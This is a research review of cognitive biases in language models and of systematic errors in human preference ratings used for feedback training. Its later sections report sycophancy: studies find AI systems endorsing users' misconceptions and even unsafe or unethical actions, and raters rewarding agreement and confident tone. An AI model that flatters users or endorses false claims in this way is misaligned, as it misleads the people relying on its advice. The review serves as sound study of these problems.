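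A model can even develop human-like features without learning from human writing. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a small model trained only on computer-generated calculations. Many were the kind needed to find a gamble's expected value, which is the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. The model's internal representations of gambles best predicted people's choices when the probabilities and values in the calculations appeared about as often as they do in the real world. The paper cites earlier work in which representations from a much larger model, trained on ordinary text, predicted such choices poorly.

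People and the arithmetic model may therefore have adapted to the same statistics in the world, rather than one having copied the other. The experiment shows that researchers can predict human choices from the model's representations, but not that the model would make human errors if it chose between gambles itself.

### Wrong answers that people do not give

If models simply copied human reasoning, most of their wrong answers to psychological tests should be the ones people typically give. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) checked whether each wrong answer matched the bias the test was designed to reveal. They gave 12 tasks to seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, and repeated each task ten times.

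Only about a fifth of the wrong answers across all the models matched the human bias. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 22% of its answers, but another 44% were wrong in other ways. GPT-4 made human-like errors in 4% of its answers and other errors in 15%. The models also gave contradictory answers, and sometimes solved a problem on one attempt but reasoned illogically on the next.

One of the tasks was the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times out of three, but people commonly think it makes no difference. The smallest Llama 2 model gave the same answer, but its explanation was that the contestant would lose by keeping the first door and win by switching, so the outcome was the same. The researchers did not count this as a human-like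 error. It would have counted as one in a test that recorded only the final answer, as most of the large benchmarks do.

These models date from 2023, and the weakest made many errors of every kind. The study also defined human-like errors narrowly, counting only the typical mistake for each task. People make careless and idiosyncratic mistakes too, and the study had no new human participants whose errors could be compared with the models' errors. The results still show that a model can do badly on a test of a human bias without having that bias.

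Models can also react in the same direction as people but to a different degree. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) found that models responded more strongly than people to nudges, which are ways of presenting options that steer a choice without restricting it. The paper warns that training on human data does not guarantee human behaviour. An exaggerated response might have started as a copy of the human response that later training amplified, or it might come from a general tendency to treat everything in the prompt as relevant.

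### When the model has already read the test

The 12 tasks in that study include some of the best-known problems in psychology, such as the Linda problem and the Wason selection task. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of such test material in training data.

Contamination can distort results in either direction. A model that has memorized the correct answers will look less biased than it is, as may have happened with GPT-3. But textbooks and websites also print the usual human answer, and a model that has memorized that one will look biased. Its answer then comes from human text that describes the error rather than from text whose author made the error.

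A language model can identify a famous problem even when its details have been changed. Shaikh and colleagues asked whether Mahesh, a very clever man who excels at mental arithmetic, was more likely to be a police officer or a winner of the Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics. He is more likely to be a police officer because there are so many more of them. Most of the models chose the medallist. GPT-4o gave the correct answer and identified the question as a test of base-rate neglect, so its success does not show how it would judge probabilities in a medical or legal case that did not look like a puzzle.

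A model is unlikely to have memorised answers to new test items, such as those Itzhak and colleagues wrote for their 2024 study, but it may still have read about the bias in general. A better safeguard is to embed the test in a realistic decision and check whether the bias persists when nothing in the prompt resembles a psychology experiment.

### Predicting a human error and making one

A model may be able to predict a human bias without tending to show it, just as a psychologist can know that most people will choose a certain $3,000 over a gamble without preferring it herself. Training on human text should encourage prediction, since continuing a story about a gambler requires some idea of what gamblers do. It is less clear how that knowledge affects the model's answer when a user asks what to do.

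Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described Centaur, a model that predicts human choices, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They wrote out the results of 160 psychological experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the participant's earlier choices. As in cross-tuning, they kept the original parameters fixed and trained only a set of added parameters, 0.15% as many as the original.

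The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each prediction by its negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%. The original Llama averaged 0.58 (about 56%), and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments averaged 0.56 (about 57%).

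Centaur also did better than Llama when the researchers changed an experiment's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they tested it on logical reasoning, which they had excluded from its training. In one set of economic games, it correctly predicted 64% of human responses but only 35% of an artificial player's responses.

Centaur shows that a language model can absorb systematic patterns in human choices, including errors, when it is trained on those choices. It also suggests that ordinary training captures these patterns less fully. Llama had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, yet further training on recorded choices improved its predictions in every experiment. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur play a game by itself, it explored uncertain options about as much as people do, a behaviour they say is missing from many language models.

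Several critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that it explains how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition, since such a system could fit almost any data with statistical regularities. According to O'Grady (2025), critics also pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. This matters for the question of inheritance because many human errors are thought to result from limited memory and time. A model that reproduces the errors without those limits has learned the pattern but not its cause, so it may not make the same error in a new situation where a person's memory would fail.

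Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, manipulated Centaur's prompts to test whether it understood the tasks or relied on superficial statistical cues. They concluded that its understanding of instructions was fundamentally limited. If they are right, some of its success comes from regularities in the sequence of choices, such as a participant's habit of repeating their last choice. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes an outside commentator who thought the critique shifted the burden of proof but did not refute the wider project. Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks, and Centaur still did best with its prompts intact. They also did not address its success in situations not seen in training.

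Models without this special training can predict human errors poorly. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict people's choices in nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They compared the predictions with a rational benchmark of always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with this benchmark at 0.94, while people's real choices correlated with it at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the choices itself, its choices correlated with the benchmark at 0.90.

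Part of the gap comes from the form of the answers. The model gave one prediction for each problem, while the human figure was the share of participants who chose each gamble. Those shares can't match an all-or-nothing rule perfectly. But the models also overestimated people's rationality when asked to predict the shares. GPT-4o even came closer to human choices when asked to predict what monkeys would do.

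The models did share one human misconception. In another experiment, they had to infer what a person liked from what that person had chosen. People who do this task assume that others choose rationally, and GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. GPT-4o seems to have acquired this assumption without the human habit of choosing irrationally between gambles.

Liu and colleagues suggest that this happens because books, articles and blog posts are edited to remove mistakes and fallacies, so the text a model learns from may make people look more sensible than they are. They did not test this by training a model on unedited text. If they are right, the errors a model is most likely to pick up by imitation are those that both writers and editors miss. For example, a prejudice that a whole society takes for granted would survive editing more easily than a mistake in arithmetic.

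A prompt can also make a model show a bias it otherwise would not. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise their expected gains by default, but become more cautious, as frightened people do, when a prompt tells them to act afraid. In one example, the model worked out that it should gamble, then declined because the user wanted it to show fear.

Many tests of bias give the model a role of this kind without mentioning emotions. Malberg and colleagues' benchmark has the model suppose it is a manager, and the medical study of GPT-4 had it answer as one of 500 clinicians. A biased answer to such a prompt may be the model's own judgement or its prediction of what a manager or clinician would say. Asking the same question with and without the role would help distinguish the two.

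## Do the biases shrink as models become more capable?

A more capable model usually reasons better and predicts text better, and these improvements could have opposite effects on its biases. Better reasoning should remove errors that come from weak logic or arithmetic, but better prediction could add errors, because a model that has learned human writing more accurately has also learned more of the mistakes in it. Early studies found evidence of both effects.

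### Two early results

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Another question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 replied only, "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. The largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the larger model's answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the text the model was trained on.

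On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, the largest model in each family was generally the least truthful. The best performer, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully. The human figure was 94%, but it comes from one participant who could use the internet, so it doesn't show how many people believe the misconceptions.

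The scoring somewhat favoured small models, because it counted "no comment" and true but irrelevant answers as truthful. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong. The researchers had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which put that model at a disadvantage. But the same trend appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used to select questions. Larger models also did better on questions that had the same sentence structure but did not involve misconceptions, so the format alone can't explain the trend.

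Lin and colleagues predicted that training models further with a goal other than imitating web text would help more than making them larger. Models released soon afterwards, including one that OpenAI trained with human feedback, did score higher, but the best still scored far below the human participant.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported the other early result in *Nature Computational Science* in 2023. They used problems like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind at once. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. These intuitive errors became more common as models grew, then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. The 2024 survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* describes GPT-4 as having overcome them too.

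The initial rise may have been a sign of progress, since a model that can't follow a question wouldn't be expected to favor the tempting answer over other wrong ones. The later fall is harder to interpret because ChatGPT differed from earlier models in several ways and may have memorized the solution to such a famous problem. The same doubt applies to the remark in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) that more recent models do better on typical cognitive tasks.

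### Beliefs and preferences

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found both trends in the same models. They tested a large advanced model, a smaller one and an older one from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama). The models date from 2022 to 2024. Each model answered 16 questions from psychology 100 times. Ten were about beliefs, such as how much a small sample proves, and six were about preferences, such as whether to take a gamble or a certain sum.

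The researchers sorted the answers into three categories. A rational answer follows Bayes' rule or expected utility. A human-like answer is irrational and matches the most common human response. They labeled any remaining answer "other" so that ordinary mistakes wouldn't be counted as human biases.

One preference question, from a 1979 paper by Kahneman and Tversky, consists of two choices. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between a certain gain and a gamble. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between a certain loss and a gamble.

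| You first receive | Certain option | Gamble with equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Gain $500, ending $1,500 richer | Gain $1,000 or nothing, ending $2,000 or $1,000 richer |
| $2,000 | Lose $500, ending $1,500 richer | Lose $1,000 or nothing, ending $1,000 or $2,000 richer |

The two rows offer the same final outcomes. Yet most people take the certain gain in the first and the gamble in the second. If u(x) is the value of ending up x dollars richer, the first choice means that

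u(1,500) > ½ × u(1,000) + ½ × u(2,000),

and the second means the opposite. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made this inconsistent pair of choices in all 100 of their answers. Llama 3 70B took the certain option both times in all 100.

The coding of this question is debatable. Bini and colleagues counted only choosing two certain options as rational and classed choosing two gambles as "other", although someone who enjoys risk could consistently choose to gamble. All four options are worth $1,500 on average, so a person who cares only about the average could pick any of them, but would have no reason to switch in the same direction 100 times out of 100.

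Newer and larger models gave more human-like answers to preference questions but more rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly right on two of the ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten.

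Across the four families, the large advanced models gave human-like answers to preference questions about 27 percentage points more often than the older models did. On belief questions, they gave rational answers about 41 points more often. Large models differed from small ones in the same directions, but the increase in human-like preferences (about 22 points) was not statistically significant. The preference results come from only six questions, which is a narrow basis for a claim about preferences in general, even though each question was repeated 100 times.

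Two financial tasks supported the split less clearly than the researchers suggest. In one, models were given a chart of a series and forecast its next values. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus random noise. People tend to overestimate that fraction, so they expect a high value to persist for too long. The smaller models made the same error, but the large ones forecast the next value almost correctly. The large models still overestimated persistence when they forecast five steps ahead, or when the prompt explained how the series worked.

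The second task was to decide how much to invest in a stock after seeing its price chart. People invest more when the most eye-catching price movements are gains. Bini and colleagues report that larger models were more human-like on this task. Their coefficients show that the smaller GPT and Gemini models invested less when those movements were gains, and that the larger versions did too, but to a lesser degree. Claude's was the only large model that invested more, as people do.

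Bini and colleagues conjecture that the trend in preferences comes partly from greater reliance on RLHF, which rewards answers that people like. They did not test this, and all 12 models had some training on human feedback. Human-like preferences can also appear without human feedback. In the 2024 experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, models favored guaranteed outcomes more strongly after training on example answers alone.

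### Size across 45 models

Knipper and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, testing 45 models for eight biases and collecting more than 2.8 million answers. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios, made 25 versions of each by changing the details, and presented every version with five levels of explanation. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the biased answer least often, 17.8% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters, gave it most often, at 57.3%.

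The Qwen2.5 family shows the effect of size most clearly because its seven models range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the share of biased answers for three of them.

| Bias | 0.5 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 60% | 8% | 9% |
| Framing | 70% | 40% | 44% |
| Anchoring | 44% | 28% | 24% |
| Representativeness | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| Average of all eight | 57% | 31% | 31% |

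Representativeness bias means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype, for example by guessing that the man with tattoos is the photographer. Larger models in this family showed no less of it. For the other biases in the table, almost all the improvement came before 32 billion parameters. An earlier study of 12 models, *MindScope* (2024), likewise found that most biases weakened from the smallest to the largest Llama 2 model, but size alone did not remove them all.

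Some of the improvement may reflect greater general competence rather than less bias. Knipper and colleagues counted biased answers without comparing them to answers on a neutral version of the same scenario. A small model that guessed at random among three options would choose the biased one about a third of the time, even if the scenario had no effect on its answer.

### Does longer reasoning help?

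In the same data, QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, gave biased answers 20% of the time, compared with 31% for Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size from the same developer. QwQ did better on all eight biases, with the largest differences in framing (18% against 40%) and representativeness (41% against 60%). Knipper and colleagues, however, conclude from their wider set of models that reasoning helps only with framing.

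Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found an even sharper divide among models in choices between gambles. They gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, varying the order, whether the wording described gains or losses, and how the odds appeared. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always chooses the higher average payoff. The choices of three leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1. For ordinary conversational models the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people depart from the agent's rule.

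The order of the options and whether the wording stressed gains or losses had little effect on the reasoning models. Both affected the conversational models, which were more sensitive to the gain or loss wording than the people were. Open models with and without reasoning training differed in the same way, and Ge and colleagues think training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference.

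The newer reasoning models were less human-like on questions of preference, contrary to the trend that Bini and colleagues found. The models in the earlier study all predate this kind of training. Ge and colleagues also found that larger models tended to be closer than smaller ones to both people and the payoff-maximising agent. A small model that chooses erratically resembles neither, so becoming more human-like doesn't necessarily mean a model has become less rational.

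They also tested open models after successive stages of training and found no systematic effect from training on preference labels. That counts against RLHF as a general explanation of human-like preferences, although the test used only three pairs of gambles and could easily have missed an effect.

Reasoning did not measurably reduce bias in a study of business decisions. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 tests of six biases from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The study compared answers with and without reasoning, using a sibling model where reasoning could not be switched off. The bias score was the shift in the average answer divided by the length of the answer scale. Ignoring the direction of the shifts, scores were 0.03 higher with reasoning (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07). Reasoning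 may therefore have made no difference, but it is unlikely to have reduced bias much in these tests.

Only anchoring clearly went in the same direction as the human bias. It appeared in all seven models, with an average shift of 0.16, or 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Framing had a strong effect in the opposite direction, averaging −0.34. The answers still depended on an irrelevant feature of the wording, so a test for only the human pattern would miss the problem. This reversal needs replication, because Malberg and colleagues found a strong framing effect in the human direction with the same benchmark. Kraishan can't say whether the difference comes from the newer models, the different scoring or the use of only five tests per bias.

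The models also reasoned only briefly. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but at that setting Claude used about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 only 118. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a model would do after thousands of tokens of deliberation.

Reasoning may have helped with the gambles but not with the business decisions because only the gambles could be worked out by calculation. A model can use reasoning to calculate a gamble's average payoff from the numbers in the prompt. When a prompt asks what share of a budget to spend on testing, there is nothing to calculate, and the anchor may be the only number available. If this is right, reasoning helps when there is a procedure for reaching the answer, whether the question concerns a belief or a preference. Reasoning models did answer consistently about gambles, which are questions of preference, while anchors still influenced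 numerical estimates, which are beliefs. None of these studies separately varied whether a procedure was available, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

### Telling a model to be rational

A better prompt might reduce a bias that greater capability leaves in place. Bini and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to think of itself as "a rational investor" who uses expected utility. Rational answers rose by about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 points on belief questions, though the evidence for the second increase was weaker. Telling the model to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered rational answers to preference questions by about 4 points.

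Longer instructions did not improve on the single sentence. Bini and colleagues added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which had no reliable effect. They then tried a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on human bias, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes. On the three questions they tested, this cut rational answers by about 29 points compared with the single sentence. They suggest that too much information can interfere. The summary may also have made the human answers more likely by describing them.

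Other prompts have also had mixed effects. In *CogBias*, instructions meant to reduce bias made models much less likely to favour an option because of its position in a list, but slightly lowered their accuracy on tests of judgement. Knipper and colleagues found that more detailed prompts reduced the share of answers showing availability bias (judging a risk by how easily an example comes to mind) from 28% to 13%. But more detail increased the share showing overattribution (blaming a person's character for behaviour, such as a job candidate's irritability, that may have other causes) from 33% to 48%.

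Kraishan tried a narrower instruction, asking the model to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five tests, but by an average of only 1.5 points out of 16, and the drop was just short of statistical significance.

### Is a human-like preference an error?

Some human-like preferences are inconsistent. In the $1,000 and $2,000 problem, suppose a financial adviser recommends the certain option to one client and the gamble to another, though both face the same final outcomes. The adviser is responding to the wording, because no attitude to risk over those outcomes would justify strictly preferring the certain option for one client and the gamble for the other.

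In other cases, an answer counts as an error only because it departs from a standard the researchers chose. In one of Knipper and colleagues' examples, the choice is between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, and they count taking the certain 100 as biased. But expected utility theory permits caution, and someone who needs exactly 100 coins for the journey home has a good reason to take them. Bini and colleagues treat the cautious answer as the rational one in their lottery problem, so a consistently cautious model could count as biased in one study and rational in the other.

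Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, is more contentious. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls and another contains an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. If they are trying to maximise their chance of winning, they must think that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the second urn, but the two chances must add up to 100%. But avoiding the second urn is sensible for someone who suspects that the organiser will fix the mix after hearing which colour they have chosen. All four of the large advanced models that Bini and colleagues tested showed the human preference in every answer.

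It also matters whose preference the answer reflects. The models in that study were prompted to give "the choice you prefer", but a language model has no savings to protect. Its answer may reflect what most people would choose, which is useful for predicting their behaviour but can be poor advice for a particular person. A retired client who can't afford a loss and a young one with decades to recover may reasonably want different investments, so advice based on the typical attitude to risk will be wrong for at least one of them.

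## What systematic mistakes do human raters make?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin" that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback will learn those errors too. Researchers can test the claim about raters by examining preference labels, without training a model on them.

Raters' mistakes are systematic only if a feature that an outsider could name in advance, such as a confident tone, misleads many raters in the same direction. Factual accuracy is the clearest standard for judging that the answer they prefer is worse.

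### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, investigated what raters' overall scores measure. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, a repetition or a refusal to do something reasonable.

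The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it far more than false statements or misreported source material did. Refusals are also easier to spot than false statements, and raters agreed more closely about which texts were refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which contained factual errors (0.64).

Raters also seem to judge particular qualities from a general impression. To check that raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different request. Raters correctly gave the irrelevant answer a lower overall score more than 97% of the time. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers, although an answer to the wrong question is no more likely to be false or to contradict itself. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decide whether an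 answer is good or bad and then find errors to match. If so, anything that improves the first impression could make false statements harder to notice.

A second experiment tested whether tone has this effect. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the models write either authoritatively or cautiously, and either in complex language or as if to a child. They then checked a sample of 300 texts to estimate the true error rates. Compared with these checks, the crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in hesitant ones. The crowdworkers thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

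Complex language did not hide errors in the same way. The crowdworkers' estimates of factual errors did not vary significantly with complexity, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers.

An instruction set the tone in this experiment, so sounding confident did not indicate knowledge. In ordinary life, trusting a confident speaker is often sensible, because people who know a subject tend to sound surer of it. The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers who proposed the hypothesis also supplied the expert judgements, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased.

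The hesitant answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with four claims has no errors 81% of the time, and an answer with twelve claims only 54% of the time. A rater who prefers the longer answer is not necessarily mistaken, since it may still be more useful, but it would be a mistake to treat its length as a sign of accuracy.

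Across all the texts, overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. An assertive tone did not necessarily raise the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the person asking. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this tendency in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of preference labels. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from its helpfulness portion and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs.

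Each feature has a value φ, which is +1 if the first answer has more of it, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are level. A Bayesian logistic regression estimates a weight α for each feature, so that

probability that raters prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

If the answers are equal on every feature, the probability is 50%. The regression starts from the assumption that each weight is close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so a feature gets a large weight only if the labels support it.

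The regression correctly predicted the raters' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. A short list of features that people can name therefore predicts raters' choices almost as well as a large neural network. This supports Yudkowsky's description of raters as predictable, although a predictable choice need not be a mistake.

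No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but the effects add up. If three features each worth 6 points all favour the same answer, the formula gives that answer a 67% chance of winning.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the most predictive features of which response raters chose. It remained so when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or removed another feature from the regression, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some of these checks. Raters also favoured truthful answers, a preference that conflicts with the first when the user is wrong.

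The regression cannot show how often that conflict ends in a mistake. Its measure of agreement includes matching the user's preferences, and a rater who rewards a meatless recipe for a vegetarian has not made a mistake. The regression also gives agreement the same weight whether or not the user is right, so raters who mainly rewarded agreement with users who were right could have produced a similar weight.

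Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the user was always wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions, including that sound can travel through a vacuum and that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Crowdworkers compared an answer that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong with one that argued for it. To make the false answer as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access.

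Crowdworkers tended to prefer corrections to answers that endorsed a user's misconception, but did so less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They were not the users whose beliefs were being endorsed, so a wish for flattery is unlikely to explain their errors. They had read a persuasive argument for a falsehood and could not look up the facts. Some of the apparent preference for agreement may therefore come from a lack of knowledge, and using better-informed raters or giving raters access to sources could reduce it.

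Flattery may matter more when people judge advice about their own lives. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Myra Cheng and colleagues on advice about personal relationships. Cheng's group found that AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical, and that users can prefer and trust such advice. In another study, the group found that preferred answers in four datasets gave excessive support to the user's self-image slightly more often than rejected answers did.

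### Separating right users from wrong ones

In the regression study, GPT-4 compared answers for agreement without considering whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to measure only inappropriate agreement. Their grader, also a language model, first identifies each claim in the user's message and judges whether it is valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values or impossible to verify. It then rates the answer's agreeableness on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Endorsing a false claim, or failing to challenge it, counts as inappropriate agreement, but endorsing a true one does not.

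They applied this grader to about 42,000 examples from three collections. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, people in five countries choose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. The table compares how agreeable the preferred answer and the alternative are.

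| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these gaps are too weak and uneven to support the simple explanation that models learn flattery from feedback because raters generally prefer agreement. Ties are the most common result in every collection, and Community Alignment has almost no gap.

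The ties affect how weak the preference looks, though, because a choice between two equally agreeable answers doesn't show whether the rater prefers agreement. Among the pairs that differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the 2023 regression, a single feature could raise an answer's chance of being chosen to about 56% at most. The two studies define agreement differently, and only the regression holds other qualities constant, but on HH-RLHF their estimates of the preference's size differ less than their interpretations of it.

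The second question is whether raters reward agreement when the user is wrong. The next table gives the same gap, in percentage points, by type of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
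| Contested, about the nature of AI | 11.1 | 12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

The HH-RLHF results mostly fit the researchers' conclusion that the preference for agreement is strongest where agreement is appropriate. Raters in that dataset favoured agreement with valid claims far more than agreement with invalid moral claims. The Chatbot Arena results fit the conclusion less well, since their largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims. Some of these figures may be based on little more than 100 comparisons, so chance could easily shift them by ten points.

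A simpler count includes all the claims and records only whether each answer agreed inappropriately. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer alone did so in 8.8% of pairs, and the rejected answer alone did so in 6.4%. In Chatbot Arena the figures were 10.9% and 8.8%, and in Community Alignment they were almost equal. The gaps are small because usually either both answers in a pair agreed inappropriately or neither did. When exactly one did, raters preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena.

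Raters also penalised answers that strongly challenged a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer did this in 6.3% of pairs, and only the preferred answer did in 2.2%. The general preference for agreeable answers therefore includes some good judgement, because it leads raters to reject needless contradiction as well as to favour false reassurance.

None of these comparisons shows that raters voted for an answer because it agreed with them. The two answers in a Chatbot Arena pair usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also have been clearer or more complete.

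The grader is another source of uncertainty. It matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items, and in all 24 disagreements it marked inappropriate agreement where they had not. When the researchers regraded the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs with two other language models, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict (one answer more agreeable, or a tie) on only 54% to 61% of pairs. The gap was still positive in every collection with all three graders. Random grading errors tend to shrink measured gaps, so the true gaps could be larger.

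### Who is rating, and for whom?

The preference for agreement also depends on the user's attitude. The grader recorded how open each user seemed to criticism. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the gap was 21.8 points when the user seemed defensive or wanted reassurance, and 13.4 when the user invited criticism. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5, which means voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Since these voters had asked the questions themselves, the simplest explanation is that they rewarded the kind of answer they wanted, whether reassurance or correction.

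As the potential harm of wrongly agreeing rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF. A general human preference for agreement would not by itself explain these opposite trends.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating procedure shapes the preference. A Chatbot Arena voter may choose whatever pleases them, while a rater for Community Alignment, a collection designed to study diverse values, may judge more deliberately. The collections also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the procedure. Three of the researchers helped create Community Alignment, which showed the least bias.

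A narrower version of the earlier finding still holds. Raters in two of the three collections modestly favoured answers that agreed with the user, including some users who were wrong, but the size of this preference varied with the rater's role, the user's attitude and the subject. Yudkowsky's claim requires only that errors be regular, and errors that depend on known conditions can be regular. But if those conditions cause the errors, developers may be able to reduce the errors by changing who rates the answers and what they ask raters to do.

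### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not record a settled preference, even a distorted one. They draw on survey research that goes back to a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people often gave unrelated answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. Many seemed to have no opinion and to be answering because someone had asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

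Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two datasets of people's numerical ratings. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a request is. They compared the scores that the same person gave to very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

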